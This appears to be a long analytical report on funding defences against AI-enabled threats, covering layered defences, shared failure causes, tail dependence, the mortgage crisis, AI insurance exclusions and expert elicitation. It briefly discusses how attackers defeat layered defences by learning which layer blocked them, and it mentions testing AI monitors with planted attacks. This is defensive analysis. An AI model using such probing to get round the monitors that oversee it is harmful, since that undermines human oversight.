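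An attacker also succeeds faster by learning which layer blocked each attempt. Suppose each of two layers stops 90 percent of attempts, and an attacker keeps trying new methods until one works. If the attacker can see which layer blocked an attempt, and can solve each layer separately and combine the solutions, they need about 10 attempts per layer, or 20 in all. If they learn only that the attempt failed, they need about 100. With three layers, the totals are about 30 and 1,000.

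Those extra attempts give the defender more chances to notice the attack. If each failed attempt carries a 5 percent chance of detection, and detection ends the attack, an attacker who can test two layers separately succeeds 48 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for one who can't. A defender can therefore get much more protection from the same layers by hiding which one blocked an attempt and investigating failed attempts. This works poorly when attackers can obtain a copy of the defense and practice on it in private, as they can with an open-weight model.

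So the objection is right about beta factors based on accident records. We can learn almost nothing about an attack from a beta factor of 0.01 derived from years of ordinary breakdowns. For deliberate threats, a funder should pay skilled testers to attack the complete set of defenses, and use their success rate instead of the formula.

The list of shared dependencies remains useful, because an attacker would most like to hit a dependency that several defenses share. Shared causes also do a lot of damage without any attacker, as the tsunami at Fukushima and the faulty CrowdStrike update did.

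### Diversity, separation and manual fallback

A funder that finds a shared dependency can buy a different kind of defense, separate the existing defenses, or prepare people to manage without them. The table compares these remedies for two layers that each fail 1 percent of the time, with a beta factor of 0.1. The sizes of the improvements are illustrative.

| Change | Chance that harm gets through |
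|---|---|
| None | 0.108% |
| Halve each layer's separate failures | 0.102% |
| Separate the layers enough to halve shared failures | 0.058% |
| Replace one layer with a different kind that fails 2% of the time but shares only 0.03% | 0.049% |
| Add a manual fallback that works 70% of the time | 0.032% |

Making each layer more reliable on its own hardly helps, because the shared cause already accounts for more than nine-tenths of double failures. Replacing one layer with a different kind of defense cuts the risk by more than half, even though the new layer is less reliable. A department that buys only the product with the best individual test score would miss this reduction.

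Using different operating systems limited the damage from the CrowdStrike outage. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* notes that computers running Linux or macOS were not affected, so organizations that also used those systems kept part of their networks running. But every extra system needs its own licenses, trained staff and updates. Shape of Code points out that, before AI, writing N versions of a program cost about N times as much as writing one. More systems also mean more places where something can go wrong. A second supplier makes a service more likely to stay available, but if both suppliers hold a copy of a hospital's records and each has a 1 percent chance of a breach, the chance of a leak rises to almost 2 percent.

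Separation keeps the same kind of defense but stops one event from reaching every copy. Examples include a generator on higher ground, a separate set of passwords, or a staged release in which an update goes to a few computers first. After the outage, CrowdStrike introduced staged releases for this type of update and gave customers more control over when they receive it. If the faulty update had gone first to 1 percent of the affected computers, and engineers had stopped it there, it would have crashed 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. However, these updates are meant to stop new attacks, so holding one back for a day leaves most customers without the new protection for that day. Separation also doesn't help when every copy already contains the same mistake.

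Manual fallback helps even against causes nobody has thought of, because it doesn't depend on why the computers stopped. It is slow and needs many people. After the CrowdStrike crash, technicians had to repair each computer in person. Most of the hospital services for which Tully and colleagues could measure a recovery time were back within 6 hours, but about 8 percent were down for more than 48 hours. They note that hospitals are often poorly prepared to work without their systems, and that doing so is associated with more medical errors. The 70 percent in the table would be far too optimistic for a hospital whose younger nurses had never used paper charts.

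The first remedy to buy depends on the shared cause. A second cloud provider protects against an outage at the first. If all leading AI models share a mistake, the remedy is a defense that uses no AI model, such as cleaning indoor air to remove pathogens. Before spending much, a funder can ask each program to switch off one dependency for a few hours and keep working. This test takes some staff time and causes a little disruption, but it often reveals dependencies nobody had listed.

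## Whether diversification survives extreme events

The one-factor model links the threats with bell curves, which assumes that disasters much rarer than its 10 percent events hardly ever coincide. If that assumption is wrong, a budget based on ordinary correlations will underestimate how often several extreme losses occur together. Banks and insurers have faced this problem before, and it once led to enormous financial losses.

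### The chance of a second extreme

Tail dependence is the chance that one loss is extreme given that another is, as "extreme" is pushed ever further out. Call a loss extreme if it exceeds its u-quantile, the level it stays below with probability u. Tail dependence is then

λ = limit, as u approaches 1, of P(second loss exceeds its u-quantile, given that the first exceeds its own)

If λ is 0.25, the second extreme event occurs in a quarter of the cases where the first does, no matter how rare both are. If λ is 0, that share falls toward zero as the events get rarer.

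Only the ranking of the losses matters here, not their size in pounds. A copula is a function that contains this ranking information and nothing else. Malevergne and Sornette, in *General framework for a portfolio theory with non-Gaussian risks and non-linear correlations*, state the theorem behind it, due to Sklar. If two losses have smooth separate distributions F₁ and F₂, there is exactly one copula C that gives their joint distribution:

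F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

An analyst can estimate how large the loss from each threat might be, then separately choose the copula C that links the losses. Both losses exceed their u-quantiles with probability 1 − 2u + C(u, u), so the upper tail dependence coefficient λ is the limit of that probability divided by 1 − u as u approaches 1.

### Two copulas with the same correlation

The one-factor model uses the normal, or Gaussian, copula, which has no tail dependence at any correlation below 1. Suppose two pressures have a correlation of 0.5. If the first is at 1.28, the threshold for a 10 percent event, the second is centered on 0.64 and has a 23 percent chance of passing 1.28 too. If the first is at 3.09, the threshold for a 0.1 percent event, the second is centered on 1.55 and has about a 4 percent chance of passing 3.09. The gap between the second pressure's center and the threshold keeps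 widening as the threshold rises, so the chance that the second pressure also passes it falls toward zero.

The Student t copula adds a shared source of turbulence. It starts with two correlated normal variables and divides both by the same random positive number. When that number happens to be close to zero, both variables become very large in size together. A parameter called the degrees of freedom, ν, controls how often this happens, and lower values make it more frequent. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives the resulting tail dependence:

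λ = 2T(−√[(ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)])

Here ρ is the correlation and T is the cumulative t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. When ν = 4, λ is 0.25 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.08 even at a correlation of zero, because the turbulence is still shared.

The table compares the two copulas at a correlation of 0.5, with four degrees of freedom for the t copula.

| Chance of each event | Both occur, normal | Both occur, t | Second occurs given the first, normal | Second occurs given the first, t |
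|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 32% | 38% |
| 1% | 0.13% | 0.29% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.026% | 5% | 26% |
| Approaching 0 | | | 0% | 25% |

The choice of copula hardly matters for events with a 10 percent chance, but for events with a 0.1 percent chance, it changes the probability of two happening together by a factor of about five.

There will rarely be enough data to tell which copula is right. If two events each have a 1 percent chance per year, a thousand years of records would contain about 1.3 years in which both occur under the normal copula and 2.9 under the t copula. Malevergne and Sornette found the normal copula a good approximation in preliminary tests on stocks and currencies, but most observations in such tests come from ordinary days.

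A funder can learn more by asking whether one event could cause both losses. The beta factor from the previous section works like tail dependence. If beta is 0.1, then in at least a tenth of the cases where one defense fails, the other fails too, however reliable the two become. A normal copula can't represent this, so it is the wrong choice whenever someone can name a shared cause.

### What happened in falling markets

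The best-known evidence that correlations change in extreme conditions comes from stock markets. François Longin and Bruno Solnik studied monthly returns from 1959 to 1996 in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in "Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets" (*Journal of Finance*, 2001).

Comparing correlations in calm and turbulent months can be misleading, because selecting months with large movements changes the measured correlation even when the underlying link is constant. The study instead compared extreme returns with what a joint normal distribution predicts, which is that the correlation between them shrinks toward zero as they get more extreme. Large gains were consistent with this prediction, but large falls were not, and correlation rose in falling markets. Spreading money across countries therefore protected investors least during large falls.

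Part of the explanation may be that frightened investors sell everything at once, and AI threats have no obvious equivalent. The study shows that an average correlation can hide a much stronger link among the worst outcomes. A funder can't infer from the study, or from correlations between benchmark scores, whether AI threats have such a link.

### The copula and the mortgage crisis

Before 2008, banks pooled mortgages and sold investors claims on the repayments. *The Devil Is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) describes how a pool was typically divided into three layers, or tranches. The riskiest tranche, about 5 percent of the pool, absorbed the first losses, and the next 15 percent absorbed further losses. Investors in the senior tranche, the remaining 80 percent, lost money only if losses exceeded 20 percent of the pool. The senior tranche could therefore get the highest credit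 rating even when the pool as a whole had a much lower one.

Whether it deserved the rating depended on how many borrowers would default together. David Li, a modeler with an actuarial background, proposed using a copula to calculate this, and the normal copula became the standard tool of rating agencies and investment banks. The next table shows how sensitive the answer is for a very large pool in which defaulted loans are worth nothing.

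| Assumptions | Chance that senior investors lose money |
|---|---|
| 5% of loans default on average, normal copula, correlation 0.1 | 0.4% |
| The same, but correlation 0.3 | 4.3% |
| The same as the first row, but t copula with ν = 4 | about 5% |
| The same as the first row, but 10% of loans default on average | 6.3% |

In a 2009 *Wired* article, Felix Salmon called Li's formula instrumental in the losses that nearly destroyed the financial system. Donnelly and Embrechts reject this. They agree that the model was too simple for the job, but they mainly blame the incentives around it. Many lenders kept none of the riskiest tranche, so they had little reason to check borrowers, and rating agencies advised banks on designing the securities that they then rated. Donnelly and Embrechts also say that some people had seen the flaw. Embrechts had spoken about the pitfalls of correlation at a New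 York conference in March 1999 and discussed copulas with Li there. RiskLab, Embrechts's research group in Zurich, credits the statistician Masaaki Sibuya with the underlying result that extremes of jointly normal variables become nearly independent far enough out in the tails.

MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, take a middle position, arguing that Salmon's argument needs qualifying but that the copula was implicated in the crash. They drew on 114 interviews with market participants. Those interviewed after the crash had a reason to deflect blame, but 29 interviews took place before it.

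The numbers in the table best fit the middle position. Replacing the normal copula would have raised the estimated risk more than tenfold, but so would a higher correlation or realistic assumptions about the loans. A funder that picks a sophisticated copula but guesses carelessly at the threat probabilities will repeat the mistake. The crisis also shows that a reassuring model can increase the danger, since investors' confidence in the senior tranches let lenders keep lowering their standards.

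### When spreading makes a large loss more likely

Diversification can fail even when losses are completely independent, if very large ones are common enough. Many catastrophes roughly follow a power law, in which the chance of a loss greater than x is

P(X > x) = x^(−α)

for x of at least 1. The tail index α measures how quickly large losses become rare. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, because the rare enormous losses add more to it than their rarity takes away.

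An insurer could hold all of one such risk or half of each of two. If it holds halves, a single event causes a loss greater than x only if the event itself exceeds 2x, which is about 2^(−α) times as likely as exceeding x. Because either of two events could now cause that loss, splitting multiplies the chance of a very large loss by about 2 × 2^(−α), or 2^(1−α). Splitting therefore lowers that chance when α is above 1 and raises it when α is below 1. With n equal shares, the factor is n^(1−α).

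| Tail index α | Chance that one whole risk exceeds a given level | Chance that two half-shares exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.62% |
| 1 | 1% | 1.03% |
| 0.65 | 1% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 1.4% |

Ibragimov (2009), in *Portfolio diversification and value at risk under thick-tailedness*, proved a general version of this reversal, in which diversification raises value at risk when losses are extremely heavy-tailed but still lowers it when tails are moderately heavy. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, showed that for independent power-law losses with infinite averages, a diversified portfolio is more likely than a concentrated one to exceed any given level of loss, not only very high ones. Ibragimov and Walden, in *Value at risk under dependence and heavy-tailedness*, found that diversification remains inferior for extremely heavy tails when common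 shocks affect all the risks and the investor can hold any of them.

Several estimates put real losses in this range. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) collects tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and for nuclear accidents, 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes, and below 1 for deaths in pandemics. Two of the four AI threats may therefore fall in this range, although the estimates come from ordinary cyber incidents and past pandemics, not from AI-enabled attacks.

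Even the worst losses are limited, since a cyberattack can't destroy more than a country owns and a pandemic can't kill more people than there are. But *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* (Ibragimov and Walden, 2007) shows that diversification can still raise value at risk if the maximum possible loss is large enough. For two risks with a tail index of 0.85, this holds at the 1 percent level if the maximum loss is at least about 2,700 times the value at risk. For 20 risks, the multiple is about 15,000. These bounds are conservative, so diversification may also raise value at risk when the maximum loss is smaller.

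When losses have a ceiling, however, spreading always helps again beyond some more extreme level of loss. It makes fairly large losses more common and the very worst ones rarer. A funder that minimizes conditional value at risk, or treats each extra unit of loss as at least as bad as the last, therefore still does better to spread across independent, equally large risks of this kind. The reversal matters to anyone who could not survive a particular level of loss, such as an insurer that would go bankrupt.

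### Why insurers stay out together

*Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* (Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, 2009) models insurers that could share catastrophe risks through reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Although the insurers together have enough capital to cover the risks, each may choose to offer no catastrophe insurance, so the market never forms. This trap can arise when losses are heavy-tailed and insurers have limited liability, meaning that if an insurer goes bankrupt, its owners can lose no more than they invested.

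A simpler example shows how waiting for others can be rational. Each insurer covers one region, and each region independently has a 10 percent chance of a disaster costing 100. An insurer fails if it has to pay more than 20, and the members of a pool share all costs equally.

| Insurers in the pool | Chance that each one fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 5 | 8.1% |
| 10 | 7.0% |
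| 20 | 4.3% |
| 50 | 0.9% |

In a pool of four, any one disaster costs each member 25 and bankrupts them all. In a pool of five, it takes two disasters to bankrupt them. If insurers will accept at most a 5 percent chance of failure, none should enter unless about 19 others do. An insurer that expects the others to stay out should therefore stay out too, and if they all expect this, they will all be right.

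California came close to this after the Northridge earthquake of January 1994. State law required home insurers to offer earthquake cover, so companies that no longer wanted earthquake risk restricted or stopped selling home insurance. This affected most of the market. The state responded in 1996 by creating the California Earthquake Authority, which pools the risk and uses money from participating insurers. Ibragimov and colleagues see a role for such a central agency because it can bring everyone in at once.

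The episode doesn't prove that the trap was the cause. Insurers also learned from Northridge that they had charged too little, which is a reason to leave whatever the others do. *Catastrophe insurance equilibrium with correlated claims* (2015) offers another explanation, in which a market can fail just because customers know their claims will arrive together. The remedy depends on the cause, since a coordinator can end a trap, but insurance that is priced too low needs higher premiums.

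### Insurers and AI

Insurers now face the same decision about AI. Late in 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to a Financial Times report relayed in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. WR Berkley proposed excluding any claim resulting from any use of AI.

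Insurers worry that a single AI model failure could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once, according to the law firm Fasken (2025). Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that the industry could absorb one company's AI failure but not a flaw in a widely used model, according to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million claim, so it expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will almost never pay more than $130 million. If instead a tenth of each client's risk comes from a fault in one model that they all use, the expected cost is still $100 million, but about once in a thousand years every client claims at once and the insurer owes $10 billion. Premiums that cover the expected cost would pay only 1 percent of that year's claims.

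AI exclusions became easier for insurers to adopt in 2026. Verisk, which writes standard policy language for US insurers, introduced three optional clauses on generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). LaPorte (2026), in *Who’s left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, reports that state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI, including requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. By November, such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*.

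Insurers are allowed to exclude AI, but *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market in which most insurers' policies still don't mention it, which leaves claims open to dispute. Saini (2026) reported in October, in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, that John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, had called for a more nuanced approach.

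Broad exclusions also don't show that accumulation is insurers' main fear. WR Berkley's wording would exclude even a chatbot error that harmed a single customer, and insurers have other reasons to exclude that, including unclear responsibility between developers and users and a growing number of lawsuits. An exclusion aimed at accumulation would look more like the one that Marketing AI Institute attributes to Chubb, which insures some AI risks but not "widespread" incidents in which one model failure affects many clients. There is a precedent in cyber insurance, where Lloyd's of London has since 2023 required its standalone policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks severe enough to impair a country's ability to function.

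CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that companies adopt safer practices to get lower premiums, so when insurers withdraw, businesses lose that incentive as well as compensation. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should require good risk management instead of excluding AI. Such requirements could make individual failures rarer, but clients who meet them could still all depend on the same faulty model.

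### What carries over to a defense budget

Ibragimov's result does not justify concentrating defense spending. An insurer chooses which hazards to hold, and diversifying exposes it to more of them. A country is exposed to all four threats whatever it buys, so diminishing returns still favor spreading the money. For example, consider two equally likely threats with the same distribution of losses, where every £10 million spent on a threat halves its chance of occurring. Splitting £20 million between them leaves the chance of a very large loss about a fifth lower than spending it all on one, whatever the tail index.

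The result does carry over when a funder decides how to spread its own exposure. If every hospital relies on one AI supplier that has a 1 percent chance of failing, there is a 1 percent chance of losing the service everywhere. Using two independent suppliers for half the hospitals each makes a total outage very unlikely, but the chance of losing half the hospitals is about 2 percent. If the health service can cope with losing only a third of them, this division has doubled the chance of a crisis. With four suppliers, a crisis requires two failures, and its chance falls to 0.06 percent. (A second supplier that backs up the first at every hospital is different, because harm then requires both to fail.)

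Mutual aid, like insurance, can fail when too few members join. If two hospitals promise to take each other's patients, an emergency at either one may overwhelm both, while a group of fifty could absorb it easily. A health ministry can enroll the hospitals all at once, as California's earthquake authority did with insurers.

Investors mostly have to accept the hazards their assets face, but a defense budget can change the hazards themselves. Changing them is especially valuable when losses are heavy-tailed. With a tail index of 0.65 and a smallest loss of £1 million, the average loss is about £360 million if losses are capped at £1 trillion. A defense that stopped any loss from exceeding £1 billion, for instance by keeping an attack from spreading between networks, would cut the average to about £30 million. Halving the number of attacks would only halve the expected loss. A funder also needs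 to set its worst case carefully, because the assumed cap can change the expected loss, and therefore the budget, more than tenfold.

A government also can't exclude certain failures from its responsibilities, as an insurer can from its policies. If insurers cover isolated AI failures and refuse widespread ones, the public will bear much of the cost of the widespread ones, so those deserve priority in a public budget. In the example of the 10,000 clients, releasing each model update to a tenth of them first would turn a $10 billion event into a $1 billion one, a reduction no insurer could achieve by holding a different mix of policies.

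## Asking experts how threats and failures are linked

No country has suffered an AI-enabled pandemic and a ruinous AI-enabled cyberattack in the same year, so a funder can't count how often the two happen together. It has to ask people who study the threats, then turn their judgments into probabilities, a process called elicitation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes elicitation as crucial for new AI risks with no historical data. A funder that minimizes expected loss can often skip asking how threats and failures are linked, as explained earlier.

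The methods are still immature. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts to list the field's unsolved problems. They note that some simpler risk models treat their variables as independent or only weakly linked, and that it is hard to get well-calibrated numbers from experts. An expert is well calibrated if events they give a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time.

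### What the MIT survey leaves open

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The highest level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

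On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies added no new safeguards. They put the chance at 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, or 12 percent with cost-effective safeguards. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which summarizes the study, notes that a 10 percent chance over five years would be intolerable under most established frameworks for governing risk.

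These estimates give almost no information about how the risks combine. With 18 risks that each have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent if the risks were independent and 10 percent if they always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because they didn't ask about it and the outcomes are probably correlated.

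The categories don't match a defense budget either. Cyberattacks and biological weapons share a category, so it's impossible to get a separate figure for each. Another category, dangerous capabilities, has a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe, but an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could belong in both categories, so the two figures may partly cover the same disaster.

A funder should also treat the levels with caution. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. Between 34 and 163 panelists rated each risk, and they disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. They weren't asked how far any particular defense would reduce a risk. A funder can use the study as a starting point for estimating single probabilities, but has to ask its own questions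 about how threats and failures are linked.

### Defining the events

If a funder asks about "a serious AI cyberattack," one expert may picture a closed hospital and another a national blackout. A usable definition specifies the damage, the place, the deadline and who will decide whether the event happened. For example, the funder could ask whether, by the end of 2031, AI-assisted cyberattacks will cause at least £10 billion of damage in Britain within a single year, as judged by a named panel. The funder also has to decide how to count events that involve more than one threat, such as a cyberattack that causes a laboratory to release a pathogen.

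In questions about how events are linked, the time window matters as much as the size of the events. A funder worried about total damage over its budget period can ask whether both events will happen within five years. A funder deciding whether two emergencies could share one response team needs to know whether they will happen in the same few weeks. If two events both happen at unrelated, random times within five years, the chance that they fall within a month of each other is only about 3 percent.

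### From one answer to a joint probability

Experts should give each threat's own probability before they discuss links, because those probabilities limit what the link can be. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a protocol called IDEA, in which each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence.

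Suppose an expert's best guesses are 20 percent for the cyberattack and 5 percent for a biological attack over the same five years. The analyst then asks, "Suppose you learn that the biological attack has happened. What is now the chance that the cyberattack happens too?" The expert says 50 percent, because a successful biological attack would suggest that dangerous AI models had become easy to get. The chance of both is then

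5% × 50% = 2.5%

If the threats were independent, the chance of both attacks would be 5% × 20% = 1%. The expert's answer implies 2.5 percent, which is two and a half times as high. It also implies a 17.5 percent chance of a cyberattack alone, a 2.5 percent chance of a biological attack alone, and a 77.5 percent chance of neither. In the one-factor model, the answer corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 between the pressures behind the two threats.

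The analyst can check the answer by asking how likely the biological attack is if the cyberattack has happened. This should be 2.5/20 = 12.5 percent. An expert who gives a very different number needs to reconsider at least one answer.

### Scenarios, comparisons and words

Another approach is to ask about the shared cause. Suppose the same expert gives fast AI progress a 20 percent chance. With fast progress, the expert puts the cyberattack at 40 percent and the biological attack at 15 percent. Without it, the figures are 15 and 2.5 percent. These average out to the original 20 and 5 percent. If nothing else links the threats, the chance of both is

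0.2 × 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.025 = 1.5%

This is lower than the 2.5 percent from the conditional question. The expert may have a second link in mind, such as one group attempting both attacks, or may have been inconsistent. The analyst should ask the expert which explanation is right before using either number.

Scenarios also save work when there are many events. With four threats and one defense against each, there are eight events and 28 pairs of events, and fully describing how likely each combination of events is takes 255 numbers. With three scenarios, 26 numbers are enough if the scenarios account for all the dependence between the events.

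A concordance question asks the expert to compare two cases drawn from the same population. An expert might be asked, "Pick two AI models at random. One is better at hacking. What is the chance that it is also better at biology?" If P is the answer and both abilities follow bell curves, the correlation is sin[π(2P − 1)/2], where the angle is in radians. An answer of 75 percent gives a correlation of 0.71. This method works for AI models because there are many of them, but there is no population of AI catastrophes to draw from.

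For defenses, experts may find it easier to choose a word. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, a method for estimating how often people make mistakes, has analysts rate the dependence between two errors as zero, low, medium, high or complete, and then converts the word into a probability. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, give the conversion:

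P(second fails, given that the first fails) = [1 + K × P(second fails)]/(K + 1)

K is 0 for complete dependence, 1 for high, 6 for medium and 19 for low. The table applies the formula to two defenses that each fail 1 percent of the time.

| Dependence | Second fails, given the first | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | 6% | 0.06% |
| Medium | 15% | 0.15% |
| High | 50.5% | 0.5% |
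| Complete | 100% | 1% |

Low, medium and high dependence work like beta factors of 0.05, 0.14 and 0.5. These numbers come from a convention for human error, not from data on AI defenses, so an expert who chooses a word should see the resulting percentage and be able to change it.

### Which questions people answer best

*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) used two experiments to compare six ways of asking people how strongly two quantities are related. Business students with some training in statistics judged pairs such as height and weight or the returns on two stocks, so their answers could be checked against data. Werner and colleagues' review reports results for several of the methods.

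| What participants gave | Result |
|---|---|
| A correlation | most accurate, with no mathematically impossible answers |
| A point on a seven-point verbal scale | good accuracy and consistency |
| A concordance probability | reasonably accurate, rarely inconsistent |
| A conditional probability | fourth of six for accuracy, among the worst for consistency |
| The probability of both | least accurate, and often impossible |

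Clemen and colleagues concluded that asking directly for a correlation is reasonable, and participants found it easier than the alternatives. This is surprising, since Clemen and Reilly (1999) had conceded that relying on experts to assess correlations "may appear to be a tall order."

The result may not carry over to rare disasters, because everyone has seen tall and short people but nobody has seen a series of AI catastrophes. "Correlation" is also ambiguous for events that either happen or don't. In the example above, the correlation between the pressures is about 0.4, but the correlation between the two events is 0.17. The correlation between the events could never exceed 0.46, because their probabilities are 20 and 5 percent. An expert asked for "the correlation" could reasonably answer 0.4 or 0.17, and the two answers would lead to different budgets.

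Other evidence is mixed. Werner and colleagues describe a later experiment in which 14 experts with statistical training judged how air pollution measurements were related. The three most accurate experts had given correlations directly, but on average, answers to the conditional questions were more accurate. The researchers drew no firm conclusion. Most studies that ask experts about dependence use conditional probabilities, and experts in a series of nuclear safety studies became familiar with the format through training.

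For a defense budget, a conditional question about a precisely defined event seems the best main question, because multiplying the answer by the probability of the condition gives a joint probability. A verbal rating or a set of scenarios can then serve as a check. In *Multiple Methods*, Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that averaging the correlations an expert gives by several methods can improve accuracy, although each additional method helps less.

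The question should also be about events as extreme as the ones the budget is meant to prevent. In many studies, experts estimate the probability that one quantity is above its median given that another is. With a correlation of 0.5, that probability is two-thirds under both the normal copula and the t copula from the previous section. But the two copulas differ by more than a factor of two in how often one 1 percent event accompanies another, so even a perfect answer to the median question wouldn't help the funder choose between them.

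### Errors to look for

The best-known mistake is to swap the two events in a conditional question. The expert above thought a cyberattack had a 50 percent chance if a biological attack had happened. Suppose the analyst recorded this as the chance of a biological attack if a cyberattack had happened. Multiplying it by the 20 percent chance of a cyberattack would give a 10 percent chance of both, which is impossible because a biological attack has only a 5 percent chance of happening at all.

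The opposite mistake is harder to catch. Suppose the expert gives 12.5 percent as the chance of a biological attack after a cyberattack, but the analyst reads it as the chance of a cyberattack after a biological attack. Multiplying it by the 5 percent chance of a biological attack gives about a 0.6 percent chance of both. That number is possible, but it would imply that each threat makes the other less likely. Asking the expert for the chance of each attack given the other exposes the mistake.

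Experts who overlook shared causes usually underestimate how strongly threats and failures are linked. An expert who pictures only the more likely future, without fast AI progress, would put the chance of both attacks at about 0.4 percent, while the scenario calculation gives 1.5 percent. To bring these causes to mind, the analyst can say, "Imagine that both defenses failed last night. What happened?" The experts list as many explanations as they can before estimating how likely a joint failure is.

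People can also see links that aren't there. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, widely reported failure. Werner and colleagues add that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one does. This is a reason not to ask experts directly for the probability that two disasters both happen.

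With three or more threats, an expert's answers about each pair can look sensible but contradict each other. Suppose an expert gives cyberattacks, biological attacks and manipulation a 10 percent chance each, and says that if the cyberattack happens, each of the other two has a 70 percent chance. Then the other two must both happen in at least 40 percent of the cases with a cyberattack, which is 4 percent of all cases. Since the biological attack happens in only 10 percent of all cases, manipulation must have at least a 40 percent chance when it does. If the expert puts that chance at 10 percent, at least one of their answers has to change. Software can make the answers consistent, but the expert should approve the changes, since the new numbers may no longer describe what they believe.

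### Scoring the experts

Some experts are better at this than others, and an expert's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In the 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed testing experts by adding questions whose answers only the analyst knows. For example, the analyst might ask a panel on AI threats how many of 50 planted software flaws an AI agent found in an unpublished test. Each expert gives a range and a middle value for every question. The analyst gives more weight to experts whose ranges are narrow enough to be useful and contain the true answer about as often as they should. Experts who score below a cutoff for accuracy get no weight.

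One objection is that a short test is noisy. Suppose experts give ranges that should each have a 90 percent chance of containing the answer. A well-calibrated expert will miss two or fewer out of ten questions 93 percent of the time, but an overconfident expert whose ranges contain the answer only 70 percent of the time will do so 38 percent of the time. Also, if an analyst uses the same questions to choose the weights and to judge the weighted answer, the result will look better than it would on new questions, so a fair test has to reserve some questions for judging.

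For AI threats, a more basic problem is that the test questions are about past events, which is why their answers are known. Someone who knows last year's cyber losses well may have no special insight into an unprecedented attack.

Skill at judging single quantities doesn't guarantee skill at judging links either. Werner and colleagues, who include Cooke, describe a study in which experts estimated how closely the amount and duration of rainfall were related in the extremes. The experts who scored best on single quantities didn't score best on the relationship. Some evidence also suggests that Cooke's original score doesn't work for combining judgments of dependence. The researchers used a separate score that compares each expert's estimate of the relationship with the one in the data, and estimates weighted by that score did better than the individual experts.

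A funder can test experts' judgments about links in a similar way. It can run planted attacks past two AI monitors, keep the results secret, and ask the experts to estimate what share of the attacks missed by the first monitor were also missed by the second. This test is most relevant to judgments about failures of defenses and least relevant to judgments about catastrophes.

### When experts disagree

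Experts sometimes stop disagreeing once they compare definitions or facts. If they still disagree, the simplest way to combine their answers is to average them with equal weights. Winkler and Clemen found that adding experts improved estimates of correlations. Werner and colleagues report that, in the same study, averaging only the best performers reduced the error considerably further. A funder without a good test of the experts can start with equal weights and check whether other plausible weights would change the budget.

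Adding experts helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. The formula for a portfolio of equally correlated assets also applies to experts' errors. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors, averaging ten experts leaves 74 percent of one expert's typical error, and averaging a thousand leaves 71 percent. *Expert Aggregation with Dependence* (Kallen and Cooke, 2002) found less dependence among experts in data from Delft than one might have supposed, but said that more sensitive measures might reveal more. People who study AI risk often read the same reports and attend the same meetings, so a funder should also recruit experts from outside that circle.

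The order in which the funder averages and multiplies the experts' probabilities also affects the result. Suppose two experts both consider a cyberattack and a biological attack independent. One gives each attack a 20 percent chance, and the other gives each 2 percent. The first expert therefore puts the chance of both attacks at 4 percent and the second at 0.04 percent, which average to 2.02 percent. If the funder instead averaged the experts' probabilities for each attack and then multiplied the two averages, it would get 11% × 11% = 1.21 percent.

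The higher figure is right for a funder that trusts both experts equally, even though neither expert thinks the threats are linked. If one attack happened, the funder would have reason to think the pessimist was right, and would raise its estimate for the other attack. The experts' disagreement about the danger of AI therefore links the threats for the funder.

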